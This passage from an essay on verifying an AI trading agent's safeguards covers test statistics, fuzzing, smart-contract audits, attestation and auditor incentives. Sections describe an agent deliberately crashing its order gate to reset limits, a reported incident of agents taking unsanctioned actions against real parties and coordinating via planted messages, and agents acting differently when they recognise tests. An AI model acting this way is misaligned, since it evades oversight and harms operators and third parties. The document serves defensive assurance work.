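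Redundancy was still useful. Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three versions and let each group decide by majority. The average number of failures fell by two thirds, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Because the versions shared mistakes, this was still far more than the average of about 0.45 failures (3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000) expected if they had failed independently.

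Operators can give reviewers different tasks to try to reduce the mistakes they share. One reviewer could try to get a twenty-first order past the gate, another could look for copies of the broker key, and a third could compare the rules with what the operators want. The overlap in their findings would then be useless for capture–recapture, but finding more flaws matters more than estimating how many remain.

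### When AI writes and reviews the code

AI coding tools can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

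The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment stayed at around half of all changes.

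This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects. They would be especially likely to miss a bypass route, because developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a bypass route may cause none until the agent uses it.

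The company makes customer-support software and was unusually keen on AI, so a trading firm's experience may differ. An order gate is also small and rarely needs to change, so it is easier to keep a person involved. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. For the trading agent, a person should review any change to the gate, the firewall or anything that handles the broker key.

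Reviewers may also check less if they trust whoever wrote the work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers examined drafts of client briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When they were told the true error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so the problem was a lack of checking, not ability. A programmer who believes that an AI tool has already reviewed the gate might also check too little.

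AI reviewers can be misled too. *Counting the Bandages* cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which language models reviewing code missed flaws because misleading information was attached to it. Removing this information restored their performance, but warning them about it did not. Operators who use a model to review the gate should therefore give it the code and the specification, but not the programmer's description of the change.

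## What a clean test record shows

Besides having the code reviewed, operators can run the gate, or the whole agent, many times and count the violations. The value of a clean test record, one with no violations, depends mostly on how they chose the tests.

### The bound after zero failures

Suppose that each order has the same small probability p of causing a violation, independently of the others. The probability that n orders cause none is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the usual convention is to reject any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves

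(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this value of p a 95% upper bound because someone who uses this method on many systems will set the bound too low for at most 5% of them.

If the example agent sends 5,000 orders in a year without a violation, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06% per order. At that rate, the operators should expect three violations in the next 5,000 orders. For any n, a rate equal to 3/n gives three expected violations in the next n orders. The ten trades that Interactive Brokers requires are too few for this approximation, and the exact bound is 26%.

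An order also counts as a test of a fault only if the fault could have appeared on that order. The restart fault can appear only when the machine restarts. If it restarted four times that year, the operators have four clean tests of this fault rather than 5,000, and the bound is 53% per restart.

### Vibe-Trading's 250 cases

Wu and colleagues report that in November 2026 they ran 250 tests of the limits on what the Vibe-Trading agent and its software may do, and all 250 passed. If they had drawn the cases at random from real use, they could conclude with about 95% confidence that the failure rate in real use was below 3/250, or 1.2%. But they chose the cases themselves to test particular limits, so the results don't support that conclusion.

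The suite covers six boundaries. For each, Wu and colleagues paired an action that must succeed with a change that the software must block or report.

| Boundary | Must succeed | Must be blocked or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trading authority | An order within the user's mandate reaches a test broker | An order after the user has revoked authority or halted trading |
| Evidence | A figure cited from the calculation that produced it | A figure borrowed from another calculation, or invented |
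| File access | Reading a permitted file | Requesting a path that leads outside the permitted files |
| Record selection | Opening a saved portfolio | Asking for an unknown portfolio, which must not return other holdings |
| Required inputs | Valuing an asset with complete data | Valuing it with a field missing |
| Coverage of the evaluation | Reaching a verdict from complete records | Reaching one after someone has removed part of the recording |

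The pairs are useful because they require permitted orders to arrive, so a gate that refused every trade would fail the suite. It also helps that the 74 cases on trading authority count the orders that reach the test broker, so a gate that reported a refusal but sent the order anyway would fail.

Deliberately chosen test cases are often much better than random ones at finding faults. Suppose the example gate accepts 101 shares by mistake. A tester who tries the numbers on either side of the limit will find this at once. A tester who picks random 32-bit quantities would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average, and one who replays the agent's past orders may never find it. But the better the tester is at choosing unusual cases, the less the pass rate reflects the failure rate in ordinary trading.

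A perfect score is also normal for this kind of suite. Wu and colleagues describe the cases as regression tests, which developers usually run again after each change. If one fails, they fix the code and repeat the test until it passes. The conclusion that "all boundaries hold" therefore goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that they held in these 250 cases and in 812 checks archived in October. None of the tests could have revealed a bypass route over the network, because network connections were off.

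A test can also pass because it checks the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues had a language model carry out four financial calculations from start to finish, and all four saved results were exactly right. But both reports on option prices described a daily figure as an annual one, and in one run the model declined in its final answer to confirm results it had saved correctly. A test that checked only the saved numbers would have recorded four successes. A test of the order gate can go wrong in the same way if it reads the gate's counter instead of counting the orders that went out.

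### Very low failure rates

Engineers who build aircraft computers need much lower failure rates than 1.2%. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With ten copies running at once, testers could expect one failure after 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, after 114 years. A reliable estimate would require several failures, and so even more time.

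Developers usually fix the bugs they find, and they might hope to predict the final failure rate from how quickly it falls. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. For the first, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the predicted rate low enough, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

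*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes a different approach and asks how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. If the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand and has watched it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

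After a clean year of 250 trading days, the chance of another clean week is 250/255, or 98%. The chance of another clean year is 50%, and the chance of ten more clean years is 9%. By the same formula, a system must have run for 10⁹ hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of running another 10⁹ hours without one.

Observers who already have good reason to trust the system can be more confident, but most of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

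These results are less discouraging for an order gate than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli mention an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The example gate is an even better case, because it receives 5,000 orders a year and a computer can test a million a second. To show a bound of one violation per million orders, or one in 200 years of trading, the operators need three million clean random tests, which take three seconds. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is correct may take longer than producing it, but checking the gate's answer takes only a few comparisons.

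Testing the language model is much slower. Vibe-Trading's four calculations took between 35 and 57 seconds each. At 45 seconds per run, three million runs would take more than four years, although operators with enough money could run many at once.

Tests of the gate are hard to make representative. Littlewood and Strigini point out that test inputs must statistically resemble those in operation, and that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another. Three million random orders sent one after another include no restarts, lost confirmations or simultaneous orders. The operators can add these events, but they would have to guess how often each one happens and in what combinations. Some faults also appear only under very unusual combinations of events. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each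 caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

They also considered whether proofs could fill the gap. In 1993, they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. The order gate now looks like a good candidate. If the operators have a proof that covers restarts and simultaneous orders, they can use tests to check what the proof leaves out, such as whether the broker interface behaves as the proof assumes.

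### Fuzzing and undiscovered behaviour

A fuzzer is a program that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs, often by making random changes to valid ones. It would be useful for testing how the code that reads the agent's proposals handles missing fields, enormous numbers and line breaks like the one that split a command in Verdi. If the fuzzer finds no violation, the operators would still want to know how much of the program's behaviour it has not tested.

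Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this problem to one in ecology. A biologist who collects insects in a rainforest will find some species many times and miss many of the rare ones. The number of species seen only once gives an idea of how many are still missing. In fuzzing, the species can be paths through the program's code.

As an invented example, suppose a fuzzer sends the gate 1,000 messages. They follow seven different paths, which occur 600, 300, 90, 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. To estimate the probability that the next message follows a new path, one can imagine that each of the 1,000 messages in turn had come last. Its path would have been new only if no other message had followed it, which is true of two messages. The estimate is therefore

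2 / 1,000 = 0.2%,

and the operators should expect to need about 500 more messages to discover another path. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs.

A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered paths by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. Here that is 2² / (2 × 1) = 2, so the gate would have about nine paths in total. Like the estimate from two reviewers' lists, this is very rough when the counts are so small.

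Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used library for reading image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, and finding another path would take about 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide, because it was 18 minutes at 12 hours but only 31 seconds at 24 hours. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and the program had not crashed.

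With no crashes in the first day's 124.8 million inputs, the 3/n rule puts the crash rate at 0.024 per million inputs at most. The Good–Turing estimate is higher because it covers every new path, including harmless ones. It is useful because it doesn't depend on noticing that something went wrong. A gate usually doesn't crash when it forwards a forbidden order, so the operators also have to give the fuzzer a way to detect such orders, for instance by checking everything that arrives at a test broker.

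Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Many modern fuzzers are designed to favor inputs similar to those that recently triggered new behavior, which breaks this assumption. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts, although Böhme's first experiments had suggested that the estimates still worked fairly well.

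The estimate can also be too high if one counts pieces of code instead of whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters a part of the program that no earlier input had reached, and the number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached code no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of the old method's.

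Even a perfect estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that sends one message at a time will never find the race between two copies of the gate, however low the estimate becomes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the estimate as the probability that an attacker discovers a vulnerability the tester missed, but only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An AI agent need not work like a fuzzer, since it can read the broker's documentation and plan its next attempt.

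### An agent that looks for the untested case

Suppose a malformed message crashes the gate, which then restarts with its counter at zero. In ordinary trading, malformed messages are rare and seldom arrive just after the twentieth order, so the system could run for years without a violation. But if the agent has detected this effect and its objective favors more trading, it can send such a message every day. The probability p then rises from close to zero to close to one, whereas the bound 3/n assumes that p stays the same.

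The agent may only be trying hard to complete its task, without any hostile aim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found an example in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

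At that rate, the probability that ten runs would show nothing is

(1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

A tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a clean record almost half the time. Reducing this probability to 5% takes about 35 runs. The models also differed greatly, which the average does not show.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that ten runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|
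| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 75% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 43% |

The 44 clean runs don't rule out failures in the other five models. If all five had the same failure rate, the upper bound on that rate would still be about 7%, and the bound for each model separately would be higher.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the actions were part of one connected series within four days. When failures cluster like this, a short series of runs is more likely to miss them than the 43% figure implies.

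The conditions were also very different from those of a retail trading agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without exceeding the agent's scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. The figures therefore don't estimate how often a trading agent would try to get around its gate, but they do show that, in a small share of runs, a capable model can do something its testers hadn't anticipated.

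AISI discovered the problem because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Its staff searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour only after that. If they had recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge, the 10 runs would have looked like ordinary successes or failures. AISI is now examining earlier evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. Operators of a trading agent should likewise log its network connections and file access during tests, as well as the orders it sends.

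### If the agent recognises the test

A clean record is worth less if the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The evidence from AISI's incident is mixed, and the institute cannot yet determine when the agents understood that their actions had real effects and when they believed the scenario was fictional. Shkolnikov's experiments with the manager and the tip also suggest that a model's behavior can depend on what others seem able to find out.

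The effect on the bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − r)n tests provide any evidence about how it behaves otherwise, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − r)n).

If the agent recognises 80% of 250 clean tests as tests, only the other 50 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1.2% to 6%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests the operators run. The operators also don't know what share of the tests the agent recognises. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests would give only a minimum for that share, because the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

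Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that thinks the test is a game may do things it would avoid if it believed real people were involved. This possibility makes AISI's 10 runs harder to interpret, though it would matter little to the people the agents targeted.

The order gate doesn't have this problem as long as its operators wrote it without a special mode for tests, because the same message in the same state then leads to the same decision. Operators can therefore trust a clean record for the gate more than one for the model. AISI similarly concludes that containment in its own tests should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

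The operators can try to remove clues that would let the agent recognize a test. They could give it live prices and news, let it send orders through the real gate, and then pass the orders to a simulated broker that replies in the same format as the real one. The agent's orders are too small to move prices much, so it would see little difference in the market. But a test that uses live news can't be sped up, and running several copies of the agent on the same day wouldn't help much because they would all see the same news. After a year, the operators would have tested the agent on 250 different days. If every day was clean and the agent never suspected a test, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% per day.

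## What a trusted third party can verify

Customers of a trading agent may want an opinion from someone who didn't build or test it. An outside auditor knows the system less well than the operators' colleagues do, and sees only what the operators provide. The auditor has three jobs, which require different kinds of access.

| Job | Question for the example agent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
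| Judging the design | Would this gate, on this network, prevent every forbidden effect? | The specification, the source code, the network settings, a list of everyone who can use the broker key, and someone who can explain what the limits are for |
| Confirming what runs | Is the program on the gate machine the one the auditor examined? | Build instructions, and a signed measurement from the machine |
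| Reporting truthfully | Would the auditor tell customers if the answer to either question were no? | A fee and an appointment that don't depend on the answer |

An auditor can do only one of these jobs well. Even an honest expert who approves a gate doesn't know what the operators install afterward.

### Audited and unaudited smart contracts

Trading firms rarely publish their audits or faults, so it is hard to measure how well audits of order gates work. The public evidence is much better for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money according to fixed rules. Like an order gate, a smart contract checks each request and acts only if the request obeys its rules. Many projects publish their audits, and large thefts are hard to hide because anyone can read the blockchain. A financial service built from smart contracts is called a protocol, and the field is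 called decentralised finance, or DeFi.

*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, found that by the end of April 2022 attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). It infers that an audit can reduce the probability of an attack by a factor of four, but calls this a rough approximation because the sample contains only 56 attacked protocols. Even a larger sample wouldn't show whether audits caused the difference, because teams that pay for an audit may be more careful in other ways, which alone could make their protocols safer.

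The bias can also go the other way, if teams with riskier protocols are more likely to hire an auditor. Suppose that an audit halves the risk of a breach, from 20% to 10% for complex protocols and from 4% to 2% for simple ones. Suppose also that 80 of 100 complex protocols have an audit, but only 20 of 100 simple ones. The expected numbers of breaches are then

- 80 × 10% + 20 × 2% = 8.4 among the 100 audited protocols,
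- 20 × 20% + 80 × 4% = 7.2 among the 100 unaudited ones.

Audits would look harmful, although they halve the risk for every protocol.

Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, found this pattern in a much larger dataset of nearly 10,000 audit reports and over 300 breaches, where audited protocols were more likely to suffer a breach before any adjustment. The researchers tried to remove the bias in several ways, such as matching audited protocols with similar unaudited ones and using an FBI warning about DeFi as an outside event that raised the demand for audits. After these adjustments, having any audit at all was not reliably associated with a lower risk.

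Audits by top-tier firms were associated with a lower risk, and so were bounty programmes, which pay independent researchers for flaws they find in the live system. Landsman and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind removes the bias completely. They also define the top tier by reputation and market share, so the result doesn't show what these firms do better. But it suggests that customers learn little from being told a trading agent "has been audited" unless they also know who audited it. The operators could also run a bounty programme by connecting a copy of the gate to a test broker and paying anyone who gets a forbidden order through.

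Some widely quoted figures can't show whether audits prevent hacks. Halborn's *Top 100 DeFi Hacks 2025*, published by a firm that sells audits, reports that only 20% of the hacked protocols had been audited, but its summary doesn't give the share for all protocols. If most protocols had been audited, the figure would suggest that audits help. If only 10% had, audited protocols would have been hacked at a higher rate than unaudited ones.

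### Losses outside the audited code

An audited protocol can lose money through something the auditor never examined. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 to study how often this happens. They found earlier public audits for 68 of the incidents and read the reports to see whether the attack had gone through anything the auditors had examined.

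| Where the attack went | Incidents | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside every known audit | 46 | $681 million |
| Inside at least one audit | 20 | $35 million |
| Unclear | 2 | $5 million |

Attacks outside the audited parts caused 94% of the losses. Two very large thefts account for much of this, but without them the share is still 72%. In one of them, attackers gained control of the accounts authorised to change a protocol's settings. Other cases involved a stolen signing key and a script that a website loaded from another company.

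For the 20 attacks inside an audit's scope, the most relevant audit was 3 to 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. Some of the code may have changed since then. Gattermayer and colleagues confirmed exactly which version the auditors had reviewed for two of the projects.

The data can't show how many attacks the audits prevented, because the dataset leaves out protocols that nobody attacked. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells reviews that go beyond the agreed code, so the result suits their employer's business. The classification is still fairly easy to check, since it is based on public reports.

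Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, finds something similar over a longer period, from January 2022 to March 2026. Of 218 thefts, 105 were from organisations with at least one public audit, and those 105 thefts made up 55% of the $7.76 billion lost. Excluding the theft of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, their share of the losses falls to 45%.

Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and the abuse of voting systems caused about half of all losses, but they hardly ever appear among the 23,818 audit findings that Beyer collected. At Bybit, auditors had examined the contract but not the screen on which staff approved transactions, and attackers tricked staff into approving a disguised change. Beyer attributes nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited organisations to causes outside a normal code audit. Eight seems more accurate, because the paper lists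 a well-known type of coding flaw as the cause of one of the nine.

An audit of only the order gate's source code would have the same limits. The operators can avoid them by asking the auditor to check a claim about effects instead of a list of files. For example, to check that no order can reach the broker without passing the gate, the auditor has to examine the key, the logins and the network as well as the code.

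### The Balancer theft

Multiple audits can still miss a flaw in the code itself. Balancer, a protocol for exchanging digital tokens, lists 11 audits by four firms (OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits, Certora and ABDK) between March 2021 and May 2023. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in its contracts.

Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) put the losses at about $128 million that day, citing an estimate by the security firm Cyvers. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* gives about $130 million. Balancer lost around $113 million of that, and two protocols derived from its code lost the rest. That split probably explains why published totals differ. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reported in March that the company behind the protocol was winding down but the protocol would continue.

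Two of the auditors have published their own accounts. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, explain that the firm never examined the contracts that contained the flaw. Balancer's developers added one of them during OpenZeppelin's second audit and another ten days after it ended. The older code was safe under an assumption that the new contracts broke.

Trail of Bits came much closer to finding the vulnerability. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes how the firm reported the rounding problem in October 2021 but couldn't determine whether it was exploitable. The firm marked the severity as undetermined and recommended more fuzzing. In September 2022, it reviewed the type of contract that attackers later robbed, but the scope excluded the math library that the contract used.

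Both firms have a reputation to protect, which is a reason to read their accounts with some caution. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and Balancer itself warned next to its list of audits that some contracts had changed after being audited.

The number of audits was a poor guide to safety here because the audits covered different things. Operators who hire several auditors should list every component of the system and record which auditor examined which version of it. For the example agent, one firm might examine the gate and another the firewall, while neither examines how the broker interprets the gate's messages.

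Operators also need a rule for findings that nobody can settle. The problem that Trail of Bits reported stayed open for four years. For an order gate, the operators could refuse to start trading until they have fixed each reported problem or proved it harmless. This is feasible for a program with a few dozen lines but would be much harder for a large protocol.

Auditors' standards also change. Trail of Bits says the industry did not consider rounding errors a major threat in 2021. It rated the arithmetic in part of Balancer's code "Moderate" then and would rate similar code "Weak" now. An old audit can therefore become less reliable even if nobody changes the code.

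### From the source code to the program

Suppose the auditor has read the gate's source code and found nothing wrong. The gate machine doesn't run this text. It runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. The auditor can check that the two correspond by means of a reproducible build:

1. The operators give the auditor the source code and the exact versions of the compiler and of every library.
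2. They remove anything that would make two builds differ, such as the date or the name of the folder.
3. They build the binary and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes.
4. The auditor builds the binary on a separate machine and compares the hashes.

If the hashes match, the operators' binary is identical to what this compiler produces from this source code. The gate is a good candidate for this method because it needs few libraries.

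The hash must also cover the gate's settings. Otherwise, somebody could raise a cap stored in the settings, like the caps in Webull's local server, without changing the hash.

Reproducible builds don't help if the compiler is malicious. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). It recognises the source code of the program that checks passwords and secretly makes the compiled program accept a second password. It also recognises the source code of the compiler, and adds both tricks to any new compiler it builds. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, because the binary will keep passing them on.

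A compiler of this kind could make the order gate accept a quantity of 5,000, even though the source code sets a limit of 100. Reading the source code of the gate or the compiler would not reveal this. The operators and the auditor would also get matching hashes, because they use the same compiler.

David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, checks the suspected compiler (A) using a second compiler (B) that is unlikely to contain the same trick.

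1. Use B to build A's source code. The result is a compiler that should behave like A, although its instructions will differ because B produced them.
2. Use this new compiler to build A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with the binary of A that one gets when A builds its own source code.

If A has no hidden trick, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave in the same way produce the same output from the same input. A hidden trick in A would make the files differ, unless B contained a matching trick. The method requires the compiler to produce the same output every time. It also shows only that A's binary matches A's source code, so somebody still has to read the source.

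Most operators are unlikely to face a sabotaged compiler. An attacker would have to target the gate's code in advance, and copying the broker key would be far easier. In Beyer's data, attacks through suppliers and software dependencies caused 3% of the losses, most of it from one theft involving a cloud database login. Still, the compiler is part of the trusted base, and an auditor who approves only the source code has not verified the compiler.

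### Remote attestation

A matching hash shows the auditor what the operators built, but not what the gate machine is running. The auditor can check that with remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the program. The program runs in an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this to AI agents. Their system addresses a developer who advertises a guardrail, meaning a program that checks what the agent does, but doesn't actually run it. It works as follows:

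1. The developer puts a public program f, which contains the guardrail, into an enclave. The hardware calculates a hash m of the program as it loads.
2. The developer then adds the agent, which can stay secret. The program f handles everything that goes into or comes out of the agent.
3. When a user sends a message x and the agent produces a reply r, f calculates d = Hash(x, r).
4. The hardware signs a document that contains m and d.
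5. The user builds f from its public source code and checks that its hash is m. The user also checks that d matches the message and the reply, and that the signature is genuine.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat the system by changing the guardrail, the signed document or the reply. The checks detected all 210 attempts, as they should if the cryptography works.

The enclave made the agent and its guardrail between 25% and 38% slower. The paper gives an average of 34%, but the four delays it lists average 30%. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, or about $1,700 a year instead of $90. A firm that trades through the example agent would hardly notice the cost or the delay.

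The proof shows that the guardrail ran but doesn't show that it works. One guardrail in the experiments, a language model that screens for unsafe content, recognised only 54% of the unsafe cases, so a user could receive a valid proof with an unsafe reply. The developer can also study the public guardrail to look for inputs that deceive it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof, and warn against advertising the system as a proof of safety.

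An order gate fits the method better than these guardrails do. The operators can prove that the gate follows its rules and then use attestation to show that the proved version is running, which is stronger than doing either alone.

Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent that can run commands inside the enclave could take it over. They suggest letting the developer add only instructions to the model, not executable code. The example system can keep the agent out of the enclave by running only the gate there.

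### What attestation leaves open for the gate

Attestation confirms that a certain program is running, but not that it is the only one with the broker key. The operators can ensure that too by keeping the key in a key store that releases it only to an enclave with the hash m. If somebody replaces the gate with another program, the hash changes and the key store does not release the key to it.

The auditor then has to check who can change the key store's rule and whether anyone kept a copy of the key when the broker issued it. Both checks depend on people and records, and the hardware can't verify either.

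The restart fault can also return. The system of Jin and colleagues keeps the whole program in memory, so a gate built this way would lose its counter whenever the enclave restarts. The operators could save the counter in an encrypted file on an ordinary disk. But somebody who controls the disk could keep a copy of the morning's file, restart the gate after the twentieth order and give it the old copy. The gate would read a count of 0 and send another 20 orders. Its hash would not change, because it covers the program and not the counter.

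As a safeguard, the gate could retrieve the account's order count for the day from the broker each time it starts. An auditor should therefore check both the signature and how the gate recovers its state.

Relying on the result also means trusting whoever makes and runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon, their cloud provider, to measure the program correctly and keep the signing keys safe. They argue that a developer who already uses Amazon's cloud needn't trust any additional organisation. Their argument is reasonable for most trading firms, but a customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider gains nothing from its signature. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from some enclaves, for instance by measuring small differences in timing.

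### A language model as the auditor

Answering some questions about a trading agent requires judgement and access to confidential records. A customer may want to know whether the agent read inside information before it bought a company's shares, but the firm doesn't want to show anyone what its agent reads. Researchers have proposed using a language model as the auditor and running it in an enclave that both sides can verify.

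The two sides first sign a written plan that names the model, the exact question, the data the model will receive and the form of the answer. The firm then encrypts its records so that only the enclave can read them. The model examines the records, and ordinary code releases only the answer.

If an audit answers only yes or no, it reveals at most one bit about the firm's records. Weekly audits would reveal at most 52 bits a year, so even a malicious auditor would need almost five years to extract a 256-bit encryption key.

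However, the model can be wrong, and attestation doesn't improve its judgement. The model also has to be public if both sides are to inspect it, so a dishonest firm can run its own copy and reword its records until the copy approves them. The plan could make this harder by listing several models and choosing one at random for each audit. If the model raises a false alarm, the firm could have the right to submit further evidence, which the model would examine in the same enclave.

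A more basic problem is that the firm supplies the records and could leave some out. For orders, an auditor can ask the broker directly for its own list of every order it received for the account, then compare that list with the gate's log. An order on the broker's list that is missing from the log must have bypassed the gate, unless the log is faulty. This check needs neither a language model nor an enclave, and it would catch a bypass route that everyone had overlooked. It works only after somebody has used the route, and only for orders placed through that broker.

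No comparable list exists for what the agent read. An auditor could choose 300 of the year's orders at random and examine the news and messages the agent received before each one. If all 300 are clean, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of tainted orders, provided the records are complete. The auditor must choose the sample, because one chosen by the firm would not support this conclusion.

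### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may find a loophole and not report it, because the operators usually choose and pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again. An auditor also loses nothing by overlooking a flaw that nobody exploits. Landsman and colleagues estimate that smart-contract auditors lose about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a client being robbed, but the loss appears to be temporary.

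The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

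- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports.
- In the second year, auditors received more money if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

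Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Randomly assigning auditors might achieve little without the repeated measurements, for example. But the experiment is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused the false reports under the old system, since the new system used the same kind of auditors and the same measurements.

Repeating measurements would be harder with a trading agent than with a chimney. A second engineer can measure the chimney's dust again, but a second auditor who finds no bypass route may have missed the same one as the first. Repetition works best for facts with a definite answer, such as whether two hashes match or whether the broker's list agrees with the log. For other questions, the customers could secretly have someone plant a few flaws in a copy of the system and see whether the auditor reports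 them. They would have little reason to trust an auditor's findings on the real system if the auditor missed or concealed most of the planted flaws.

Operators can copy the rest of the arrangement more easily. A broker that offers trading agents could collect a fee from every operator, draw an auditor at random from a list, and receive the report directly. But the broker would lose some business if strict audits drove operators away, so an industry body or an insurer might be a better choice.

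### Outside audits of AI developers

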